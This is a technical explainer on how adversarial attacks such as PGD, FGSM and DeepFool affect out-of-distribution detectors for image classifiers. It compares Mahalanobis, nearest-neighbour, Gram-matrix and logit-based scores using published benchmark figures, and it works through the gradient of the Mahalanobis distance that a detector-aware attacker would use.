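# How adversarial attacks defeat feature-space out-of-distribution detectors: Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and Gram matrices

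## What do feature-space and logit-based detectors compute, and what does an attacker change?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the model's training data. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are called in-distribution. An image classifier needs OOD detection because it has no "none of these" class, so a network trained to sort photographs into ten classes will also put an X-ray into one of the ten, often with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled random noise with an average confidence of 91%.

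An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model give a wrong result. Such attacks can also fool detectors, and researchers disagree about whether detectors that measure distances inside the network withstand them better than detectors that use only its outputs. Much of the disagreement depends on what a given detector computes and what a given attacker is trying to achieve.

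### From image to features to logits

An image enters the network as an array of numbers, three per pixel, so a 32-by-32 colour image is a list of 3,072 values. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The numbers at an intermediate layer are the image's features. At the penultimate layer, the one just before the output, they form a single vector f(x), which has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a common small network. The output layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit:

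zⱼ = wⱼ · f(x) + bⱼ

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and the bias that training has settled on for class j. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

With ten classes, the last layer reduces 512 features to ten weighted sums. Many feature vectors therefore give the same logits, and two images with identical logits can have penultimate-layer features that are far apart.

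A post-hoc detector leaves all of this unchanged. It adds a function that scores each input and a threshold for accepting or rejecting it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) point out in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that this method is attractive because it works on already trained classifiers. Logit-based scores need only the outputs, while feature-space scores need the intermediate numbers and usually a pass over the training images to record what normal features look like.

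In this report, a higher score means a more OOD-like input, and the detector rejects any input that scores above the threshold. Many papers, including the one by Stoica and colleagues, use the opposite sign, so the same attack may maximise the score in one paper and minimise it in another.

### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance, in percent, that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images score 3, 5 and 6. The OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 88.9. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100, and random guessing gives 50.

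If an attacker now alters the three OOD images so that their scores drop to 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the OOD image has the higher score in only three of the nine pairs, and the AUROC falls to 33.3. A value below 50 means that the altered images usually look more normal to the detector than normal images do. The defender can't solve this by flipping the sign of the score, because the defender doesn't know which images an attacker has altered. Flipping it would give an AUROC of 66.7 on the altered images but only 11.1 on the unaltered ones.

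Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the AUROC stays the same if one negates the scores and swaps which group counts as positive. AUROC values from papers with opposite sign conventions can therefore be compared directly.

The second common measure, FPR95, is the percentage of OOD images that pass the detector when the threshold lets through 95% of in-distribution images, or 950 out of 1,000. A lower FPR95 is better. Some papers instead report the percentage of OOD images caught at that threshold, which is 100 minus FPR95.

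### Scores from the logits

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. The classifier's top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, so 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ serves as an OOD score. They measured an AUROC of 95% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with images of indoor and outdoor scenes as the OOD data.

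Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 11, 5 and 4 give a top probability of 0.997, and so do logits of 7, 1 and 0. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a temperature, which can be left at 1. The energy is close to minus the largest logit, so the two inputs above have energies of about −11 and −7, and the second is more OOD-like. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a street-view house number from SVHN had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

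Averaged over six OOD datasets, replacing maximum softmax probability with the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.04 to 33.01 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, but raised AUROC only from 90.90 to 91.88. On SVHN, FPR95 improved from 48.49 to 35.59, while AUROC fell from 91.89 to 90.96. *TriScore* (2026) attributes energy's advantage to preserving the scale of the logits. However, some classes receive larger logits than others as a lasting by-product of training, so part of an energy score may reflect the class and have little to do with the input. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the score.

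### Scores from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the score that most later work on feature distances starts from. One runs the training images through the network and averages the feature vectors of each class j to get a class mean μⱼ. Then one pools the deviations of all training images from their own class means into a single covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary in each direction and how they vary together. For a new image, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class j is

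Dⱼ(x) = (f(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μⱼ)

and the score is the smallest of these, minⱼ Dⱼ(x), the distance to the closest class.

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary Euclidean distance by using the inverse matrix C⁻¹. This matrix divides the squared deviation along each independent direction by the training data's variance in that direction, so deviations count more where normal images hardly vary. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score where the variance is 4, and 100 where the variance is 0.01.

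Lee and colleagues justify the choice with a result from classical statistics. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with a common covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, and a softmax classifier can have features that are far from Gaussian. The score is still well defined in that case, but it can no longer be interpreted as a log-density.

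"The Mahalanobis detector" can mean either the plain distance formula or the version with two refinements from Lee and colleagues. They shift each image slightly to lower its distance before scoring it, and they take a weighted sum of scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and SVHN as OOD data, the plain score reached an AUROC of 93.92, the version with both refinements 99.14, and maximum softmax probability 89.88. An attack on the plain version is by itself little evidence about the full one.

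The plain version does worst on near-OOD data, meaning images that resemble the training set in style and differ only in what they depict. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked for the cause in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. In the 120 feature directions of largest variance, OOD images lay clearly farther out than in-distribution ones. In the remaining directions the two groups looked alike, yet those directions made up a large part of the sum and drowned the difference. Their fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance,

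R(x) = minⱼ Dⱼ(x) − D₀(x)

where D₀ is the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training features without regard to class. Directions that carry no information about class contribute about equally to both terms and cancel. The AUROC rose from 74.98 to 81.08. The score can be negative, since it is a difference.

However, the plain distance did slightly better than the relative one, 94.42 against 93.09, when Ren and colleagues further trained a large pre-trained network on CIFAR-100. They guess that the extra training removes most of the uninformative directions. For networks trained in the ordinary way, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again reports weak near-OOD results for the plain distance on a standard benchmark.

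Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the features of each class, and the features failed it. Their score uses the training features themselves. They divide every penultimate feature vector by its own length, u = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖, store these vectors for the whole training set, and measure

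rₖ(x) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

where u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. Because all the vectors have length 1, the distance lies between 0 and 2 and depends only on the angle between them. The choice of k is a matter of tuning: Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 29.15% for nearest neighbours, 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance and 38.02% for energy. But no ranking of these scores holds on every dataset, even without an attacker. Mahalanobis distance let through 6.02% of the images in one dataset and 83.50% of the scene photographs in another, while the nearest-neighbour score let through between 18.50% and 47.84%.

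*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) computes correlations between feature channels at many layers and adds up how far each one falls outside the range seen in training images of the predicted class.

### How an attacker changes an image

Studies set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a different one, which would prove nothing. An L-infinity budget caps the change to each colour value separately. A budget of 8/255, for example, lets each value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. An L2 budget caps the total Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels. On a 32-by-32 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255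 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, so the numbers for the two budgets are not interchangeable.

The standard method for spending the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common test. The attacker picks an objective L, such as the classifier's error on the correct label, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the objective, and then returns the image to the budget:

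x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

Π is the projection. With a starting pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, four steps in the same direction bring the value to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step the size of the whole budget.

PGD only climbs locally, so it could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but at very similar values of the objective. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence concerns the smooth error function of a classifier. If the attacker replaces L with a detector's score, the method's success depends on that score's gradient. Where that gradient is missing or useless, the attacker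 needs a surrogate gradient from a smooth stand-in.

### Three goals, with and without the detector in view

Attacks in this literature have different goals. In the classical case, the attacker alters an in-distribution image so that the classifier gives it the wrong label, such as "truck" for a cat. The detector can still catch the attack by flagging the altered image as abnormal. Lee and colleagues tested their score on such images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, it detected 95.8% of those altered by one strong label-changing method.

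A different attacker starts from an OOD image and wants the system to accept it. The image has no correct label, and the attacker may or may not care which class the system assigns. A third attacker wants the system to reject a normal image. This causes false alarms and can make the system useless even if every label is correct. Fort (2022) carried out both attacks on the Mahalanobis score of a large image network in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*. Small pixel changes raised the score of a normal picture of a crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800, well within the range of OOD images, and lowered the score of an OOD airplane from about 2,800 to about 600.

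An attack with any of these goals can be detector-unaware or detector-aware. A detector-unaware attack optimises only for the classifier's label, while the objective of a detector-aware attack, also called adaptive, includes the detector's score or the features used to compute it.

| Goal | Detector-unaware | Detector-aware |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution image gets a wrong label | Raise the classifier's error and ignore the score | Raise the error and hold the score below the threshold |
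| OOD image gets accepted | Push the image towards a confident label; any drop in the score is a by-product | Lower the score itself, or copy the features of a normal image |
| In-distribution image gets rejected | No direct version; rejection happens only as a side effect | Raise the score |

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute any gradient, but may still leave the detector out of the attack's objective. A paper can therefore accurately describe its attacks as white-box without testing the detector against attacks designed to evade it.

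When the attacker targets the detector's score directly, the AUROC can fall far below 50. Stoica and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on several scores with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability dropped to 3.76 when they altered the OOD images and to 27.89 when they altered the in-distribution images. The order reversed for the energy score on CIFAR-100, where the values were 5.23 and 2.11, so neither attack is always stronger.

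*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of attacks that start from OOD inputs. Earlier work had almost always started from training or test images. The study keeps a perturbation budget, even though an OOD image has no true label to preserve, because the attacker may need the content to stay recognisable. For example, an attacker might alter a shop logo so that a car's camera misreads it as a traffic sign. The budget also shows how close a successful attack lies to an arbitrary starting image.

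Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors. The first, ODIN, computes a softmax confidence after rescaling the logits and slightly changing the image. It caught more than 78% of the unaltered images in every OOD dataset they tried. After PGD with a budget of 16/255, it missed 97.4% of the altered images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The second, a classifier retrained to give flat probabilities on OOD inputs, missed at most 47.5%, and even unlimited changes did not bring that near 100%. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this classifier's gradients were uninformative, in which case the lower figure would mostly reflect a weakness in the attack.

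The attack on ODIN aimed for a confident label in a randomly chosen class. Its objective did not include ODIN's score, so the attack was detector-unaware by the definition above, although Sehwag and colleagues class most of their experiments as adaptive. It still worked because a confidence-based detector accepts images that the network labels confidently. A feature-space detector can still reject such an image, because the image can lie far from every class mean despite its confident label. Both detectors that Sehwag and colleagues attacked used only the network's outputs, so the success rates carry over to Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour or Gram-matrix scores only if an attacker can also control the features.

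## Why were feature-space detectors thought harder to fool?

The basic argument for feature-space scores is that an attacker who raises the logit of a wrong class doesn't control how the features change, so a detector that measures them may still flag the image as abnormal. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from tests in which the attacker didn't try to evade the detector.

### What the output layer discards

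Lee and colleagues called the output space of a classifier "label-overfitted". Training adjusts the output layer only to separate the classes, so a high probability means that an image lies far from the boundary between classes, not that it resembles the training data. An image unlike any in the training data is still classified as a truck with high confidence if it lies far on the truck side of the boundary.

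*CORE* (2026) makes the same point with linear algebra. The logits depend only on the part of a feature vector that lies in the span of the output weights, so with 512 features and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions have no effect on any logit.

A toy network has three features and two classes. Its logit for class 1 equals the first feature, and its logit for class 2 equals the second. Normal images of class 2 have features near (1, 5, 0), and their third feature varies with a standard deviation of only 0.03. An attacker turns an image of class 1 into one with features (1, 5, 0.3). Its logits are 1 and 5, the same as those of a normal class 2 image, so any score computed only from the logits is the same for both. But the third feature alone adds 0.3² / 0.03² = 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

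The attacker in this example had no reason to keep the third feature at 0. Each pixel affects many features, so changing pixels to raise one logit usually disturbs unrelated features too, and the detector catches the attack through this side effect. But an attacker who knows about the third feature can remove this protection by also optimizing to keep that feature at 0.

Features also lose some information about the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features lie far from the training features, not whether the input comes from another distribution. For example, a network that learned to tell cats from dogs may give a fox the same features as a dog. No distance computed from those features can then separate foxes from dogs, even without an attacker.

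### Deviations where normal images hardly vary

The toy example depends on the inverse covariance matrix, which turned a deviation of 0.3 into a contribution of 100. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined how much of the score's success comes from this weighting. They wanted to explain why the score works even though it assumes that every class has the same covariance. That assumption is implausible because a softmax classifier compares features largely by angle, so its classes tend to spread out from the origin in different directions, like spokes.

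They used principal component analysis, which finds independent directions in the data and sorts them by variance. If yᵢ is an image's deviation from the mean along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along it, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a plain sum:

D = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

One can therefore compute the distance from any subset of directions. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, the nine directions of largest variance accounted for about 70% of the total. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared distances computed from these nine with distances computed from the other 503, both for classifying CIFAR-10 images and for detecting house numbers from SVHN.

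| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC with SVHN as OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 88.09 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.05 |

The nine directions that suffice for classification are weaker for detection than the other 503, which are almost useless for classification but account for all of the detection performance. A version of the score that ignores the classes and measures distance to one overall Gaussian also reached 93.92. Lee and colleagues had derived their score from a classifier and treated it as a kind of prediction confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that this explanation of its success is wrong.

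Kamoi and Kobayashi's conclusion strengthens the case for robustness, at least against attackers who ignore the detector. A label-changing attack manipulates prediction confidence, which hardly affects the Mahalanobis score. They also found that images altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spread more widely than normal images, even along the directions of small variance.

This pattern doesn't hold for every kind of OOD data. In the near-OOD test of Ren and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, the directions of large variance were the useful ones. Their relative distance subtracts D₀, the class-free distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi found sufficient. The results are compatible because house numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in overall appearance, while the two CIFAR sets differ only in what they show. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*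 points out, the best distance depends on the OOD data, which the defender doesn't have in advance.

### Several layers at once

As one of two refinements to the plain score, Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers. This alone raised the AUROC in their SVHN test to 98.37. Distances from early layers often separated abnormal images better than the distance from the last layer.

The hope is that an attacker's image would have to look normal at every layer to avoid detection. Yang, Chen and colleagues argue in *ML-LOO* (2019) that the middle layers could help because an altered image starts out almost identical to the original but ends up in a different class, so its features must diverge from the original's somewhere in between. They report that middle layers still show signs of uncertainty when the final output is confident. Papernot and McDaniel had made a related robustness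 claim in 2018 for deep k-nearest neighbours, which looks up neighbours at several layers.

Lee and colleagues tested their detector on images altered by four attacks:

- FGSM takes a single step.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in smaller steps and closely resembles PGD.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the nearest class boundary.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack trades the size of the change against success in changing the label.

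They compared it with the best method until then, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around that image. The AUROCs on a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network were as follows:

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, tuned on each attack | 99.94 | 99.57 | 91.57 | 95.84 |
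| Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM only | 99.94 | 98.91 | 78.06 | 93.90 |
| LID, tuned on each attack | 99.69 | 96.28 | 88.51 | 82.23 |
| LID, tuned on FGSM only | 99.69 | 95.38 | 71.86 | 77.53 |

The 95.8% that the paper's introduction gives as the detection rate for Carlini–Wagner images is probably an AUROC. The results table and its discussion present the number that way, and Kamoi and Kobayashi obtained an AUROC of 95.9 when they repeated the test.

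These results are strong, but the test conditions favoured the defender. The layer weights came from a logistic regression on a tenth of the test images and their attacked versions, so the "tuned on each attack" rows are for a detector already fitted to examples of the attack. Without those examples, the AUROC against DeepFool dropped by more than 13 points, and on an SVHN network it dropped from 95.73 to 72.20.

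The attacks also changed the images a lot. The largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.25 for FGSM, 0.36 for DeepFool and 0.08 for Carlini–Wagner. The FGSM figure is about 64 steps out of 255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, or about 13 to 16 steps if the usual preprocessing had already stretched them four- or fivefold. Either way, it is more than the 8 steps common in later tests, and larger changes are easier to detect.

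Kamoi and Kobayashi ran the same four attacks against their class-free version of the Mahalanobis detector. On the 34-layer CIFAR-10 network, it scored within half a point of the original on each attack. On CIFAR-100, it scored 73.5 against DeepFool, compared with 85.3 for the original, so class information helps against some attacks that push inputs just across a decision boundary.

Their experiments also show that the multi-layer score depends heavily on its weights, even without an attacker. For a CIFAR-100 network of the same type, with scene photographs from the LSUN dataset as OOD data, the AUROC was 98.2 with weights fitted on such photographs and 43.4, which is worse than guessing, with weights fitted on house numbers. Extra layers give an attacker more conditions to satisfy, but weighting them badly can worsen detection by more than the layers improve it.

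### The garbage-image test

None of those four attacks took the detector into account, but Lee and colleagues tested one that did in Appendix E of their paper. They assumed the attacker knew the network's weights, the class means and the covariance matrix, which they considered demanding because computing the means and covariance takes information about the training data. The attacker picked a target class and searched for an image that minimised the squared Mahalanobis distance to that class's mean. One version minimised the distance only at the penultimate layer, and the other did so at the end of every block. The resulting "garbage images" looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the target class.

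Lee and colleagues then measured how well four detectors separated the garbage images from normal CIFAR-10 test images. In both versions their own detector did better than maximum softmax probability, ODIN and LID. They concluded that the method "is robust to the attacks".

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A detector that rejects large distances should accept any image whose distances are small enough at the layers it uses. If it caught the garbage images, the search had probably not brought the distances into the normal range at every layer. The version that targeted only the penultimate layer left the distances at other layers unconstrained, so the detector could still catch the image there. The version that targeted every block may have failed because the task is hard or because the search was weak, and neither the test nor the detector's advantage over three others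 shows which.

The objective also left out the full method's small shift to each image before scoring. Lee and colleagues noted that this shift was very useful for catching the garbage images. They don't discuss why, but a likely reason is that a garbage image already lies near a minimum of the distance. The shift uses only the sign of the gradient and has a fixed size, so near a minimum it can overshoot and increase the distance, while it usually reduces the distance for an ordinary image. An attacker could deal with this by including the shift in the objective.

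The test also covered only attacks that produce noise, so it did not show that the detector resists small changes to real OOD photographs, which are the more practical threat. Later attacks that optimise the Mahalanobis score on real photographs contradict Appendix E's conclusion.

### The lead on unaltered images

Mahalanobis scores got part of their reputation from performing well without an attacker, and variants still lead on recent tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a difficult OOD set from labelling errors in ImageNet-1K, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their set contains 655 images from the official validation data that show none of the 1,000 classes. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers, and a Mahalanobis-type score had the lowest FPR95 on six.

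In all six cases, the best detector was either Mahalanobis++, a 2025 variant by Müller and Hein that divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, or its relative form. The margins were small, for example 64.4% against 67.2% for the next-best score on the largest classifier, and the best detectors still accepted most of the OOD images.

The plain distance did much worse on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its AUROC was 61.5, compared with 71.8 for maximum softmax probability, 71.5 for energy and 54.1 for nearest neighbours. On a transformer, a newer type of network, the plain distance did better than maximum softmax probability, with 81.4 against 75.5. *CORE* reports a similar pattern across its benchmarks, where feature-based scores showed the largest gap between convolutional networks and transformers, and logit-based scores were the most consistent.

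### Sixteen detectors against attacks on the classifier

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) make the broadest comparison of post-hoc OOD detectors under attack in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*. They distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, and test only the first kind. They list detector-aware attacks as the last level of a proposed testing scheme, but don't regard withstanding them as the ultimate goal of an OOD detector.

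The study altered in-distribution test images so that the classifier mislabelled them, then measured how well 16 post-hoc detectors separated the altered images from unaltered ones. The AUROCs therefore measure how well the detectors catch these mislabelled images, not OOD images that an attacker has disguised as normal.

For PGD and FGSM the budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool has no fixed budget, since it looks for a minimal change. A fourth attack, masked PGD, changes only a small random square of the image, but without limit, so the change is visible. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K, each attack changed the label of at least 93% of the images. The AUROCs for six of the scores were:

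| Score | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 89.98 | 52.93 | 49.18 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23 | 50.99 | 73.33 | 65.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.74 | 48.40 | 68.43 | 58.09 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.08 | 22.21 | 70.45 | 60.76 |
| Energy | 0.12 | 10.64 | 74.42 | 63.79 |
| Gram | 0.07 | 4.36 | 59.67 | 55.04 |

Under PGD, the two Mahalanobis scores separate altered images from normal ones almost perfectly. Energy has an AUROC of only 0.12%, which means an altered image looks more suspicious than a normal one in about one pair out of 800. Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6%.

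But using features doesn't explain which detectors withstood the attack. The nearest-neighbour score uses the same penultimate layer as the Mahalanobis score and was barely better than guessing. ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the main directions of the training data, fell to 5.16. ViM includes the kind of information that the output layer discards, so including it is clearly not enough to withstand the attack. ViM may have failed because PGD inflates the logits so much that they outweigh the feature part of the score.

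For the Gram row, Lorenz and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Huang, Geng and Li on using gradients to detect distribution shifts. That paper describes a different detector from the Gram-matrix method of Sastry and Oore. The row may give results for either detector, so the 0.07 is weak evidence about Gram matrices.

The Mahalanobis advantage disappears under DeepFool and FGSM. Under DeepFool, the plain distance does no better than guessing and scores more than 14 points below energy. Under FGSM, it is close to guessing at 52.93, more than 21 points below energy, which also does slightly better than the relative distance. Lorenz and colleagues write that only the two Mahalanobis scores partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on this network, but their figures fully support this only for PGD. For masked PGD, only the plain distance works.

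On the smaller ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR, the differences are less extreme:

| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 84.48 | 79.60 | 84.18 | 52.53 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.70 | 85.75 | 77.08 | 80.96 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.18 | 85.84 | 43.07 | 63.06 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 43.62 | 86.85 | 27.04 | 65.92 |
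| Energy | 39.61 | 84.71 | 24.49 | 65.44 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance again leads under PGD, but its AUROC of 84.48 is far from safe. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 47.81%, so it missed almost half of the altered images. Under DeepFool on CIFAR-10, maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest score, beats every feature-space score in the table. The relative Mahalanobis distance holds up best across attacks. On CIFAR-100 it reached an AUROC of 80.96 against DeepFool, while none of the other 15 detectors exceeded 69.

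Lorenz and colleagues also report results for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and for Swin-T, a transformer. The two columns should be for different networks and datasets, but they are identical, and within each column the FGSM figures match the DeepFool figures. This looks like a copying error, so only the CIFAR and ResNet-50 figures are usable, and there is no reliable evidence about transformers in the benchmark.

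*TriScore* fills part of that gap by testing detectors on four ImageNet classifiers, two of them transformers, against ten attacks that were not designed to fool the detector. Several strong detectors performed close to random guessing on at least one classifier, and that classifier varied by detector. A good result on ResNet-50 may therefore not carry over to another network.

On ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis distance separated PGD images almost perfectly, even though it was one of the weaker scores for unaltered OOD images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, with an AUROC of 61.5. Mahalanobis++, the variant that did best on clean data, was not among the 16 detectors that Lorenz and colleagues tested. Because different scores led on clean data and under PGD, success in one setting is not evidence of success in the other.

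### Does PGD overshoot?

Lorenz and colleagues attribute the resilience of the Mahalanobis distance to its use of covariance. This can't be the full explanation, because the covariance matrix is the same under DeepFool, where the advantage disappears. The images each attack produces must also contribute to the difference.

After the label has changed, PGD uses its remaining steps to raise the classifier's error further, which keeps increasing the wrong logit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that, against one defence, PGD produced images with abnormally large confidence values because it maximises those values, while attacks that search for the smallest change produced images very close to the decision boundary. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports that altered images with high confidence in the wrong label tended to have more abnormal activation patterns inside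 the network, which made them easier to detect. DeepFool's images, which were changed just enough to flip the label, were sometimes hard to detect.

Together these findings suggest that PGD overshoots in feature space. It may move an image past the region where normal images of the wrong class lie, so that a distance score can detect it even though the logits show higher confidence in that class. This is an inference, since Lorenz and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved.

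Their ResNet-50 figures fit the idea. A low AUROC for energy means that the altered images have unusually large logits, so it can serve as a rough sign of overshoot. From PGD to masked PGD, the AUROC of energy rises from 0.12 to 10.64, while that of the Mahalanobis distance falls from 99.95 to 89.98. Under FGSM and DeepFool, where the AUROC of energy is above 60, the Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance. The FGSM result also rules out the simpler explanation that detection depends mainly on the size of the pixel change. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so on that explanation the Mahalanobis distance should detect it as easily as PGD.

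Overshoot might also explain why nearest neighbours did poorly. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on the direction of a feature vector, so if PGD mainly makes the features longer in the direction typical of the wrong class, the distance will barely change.

Other results fit the overshoot idea less well. On CIFAR-10 the plain distance still reaches 79.60 against DeepFool, which shouldn't leave much overshoot to detect. Yang and colleagues used a form of the Carlini–Wagner attack with a setting for how confident the classifier must be in the wrong label, and mixed images of different confidence levels. The Mahalanobis detector and several others performed poorly. Yang and colleagues suspect that such detectors work only for altered images near the decision boundary, whereas the overshoot idea predicts that images far beyond it are easier to detect.

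The conflict may come from the set-up. Their experiments used the version of the Mahalanobis detector with trained layer weights, and one set of weights may not suit both low- and high-confidence images. The Carlini–Wagner attack also keeps the pixel change small while it raises confidence, so it may disturb unrelated features less than PGD does. Both explanations are guesses. A direct test would be to record the Mahalanobis distance after every PGD step and compare its value when the label changes with its value at the end of the run. If most of the increase comes after the label changes, an attacker could escape much of the detection by stopping earlier, without knowing that there is a detector.

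## How does an attacker who knows about a Mahalanobis detector evade it?

An attacker who knows about the detector can lower the Mahalanobis distance directly instead of hoping to stop the attack early enough. The squared distance is a smooth function of the features, so backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, can compute how each pixel affects it. PGD can therefore use the detector's score as its objective, as Fort did with the crab and the airplane.

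### The gradient of the distance

Take the distance to a single class with mean μ, and write d = f(x) − μ for the offset of the image's features from that mean. A small change δ to the image changes the features by about Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per feature and one column per pixel value, whose entries give the rate at which each pixel value changes each feature. The squared distance becomes

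(d + Jδ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (d + Jδ) ≈ dᵀC⁻¹d + 2 dᵀC⁻¹Jδ

The approximation leaves out the term that contains δ twice, which is negligible for small changes. The factor 2 appears because C⁻¹ is symmetric, so the two mixed terms are equal. The gradient is the vector that multiplies δ:

∇D(x) = 2 Jᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.04, and an image has the offset (2, 1). Its squared distance is

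D = 2² / 4 + 1² / 0.04 = 1 + 25 = 26

and the gradient with respect to the features, before J translates it into pixels, is

2C⁻¹d = (2 · 2 / 4, 2 · 1 / 0.04) = (1, 50)

The second feature is closer to its mean than the first, yet it contributes 25 of the total distance of 26. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces the distance by 4.75, while lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces it by about 0.1. The weighting that makes the detector sensitive to the second feature also makes the gradient larger for that feature, so the attacker corrects it first.

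The variances in the example are realistic. In the CIFAR-10 network that Kamoi and Kobayashi examined, the nine directions of largest variance had, on average, about 130 times the variance of the other 503.

However, the attacker controls the pixels and can change the features only through them. If no pixel had much influence on the second feature, that feature's row in J would be close to zero and the attacker could not use the gradient of 50. But a feature that varies little across normal images can still respond strongly to deliberate changes in the pixels. FGSM moves images along the low-variance directions although it is not designed to, so an attacker who targets those directions can probably move the images back.

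An attacker who only wants an OOD image accepted can minimise the Mahalanobis distance D alone. An attacker who also needs a particular label minimises the classifier's error on that label plus λD, where the weight λ sets how much the distance counts.

### The closest class and the shift before scoring

If an image has squared distances of 26, 31 and 40 to three classes, its score is 26. A small pixel change affects the score only through the distance to the closest class, so the gradient of the score is the gradient of that distance. It is undefined only when two classes tie for closest. If a step makes another class the closest, the next step uses the distance to that class.

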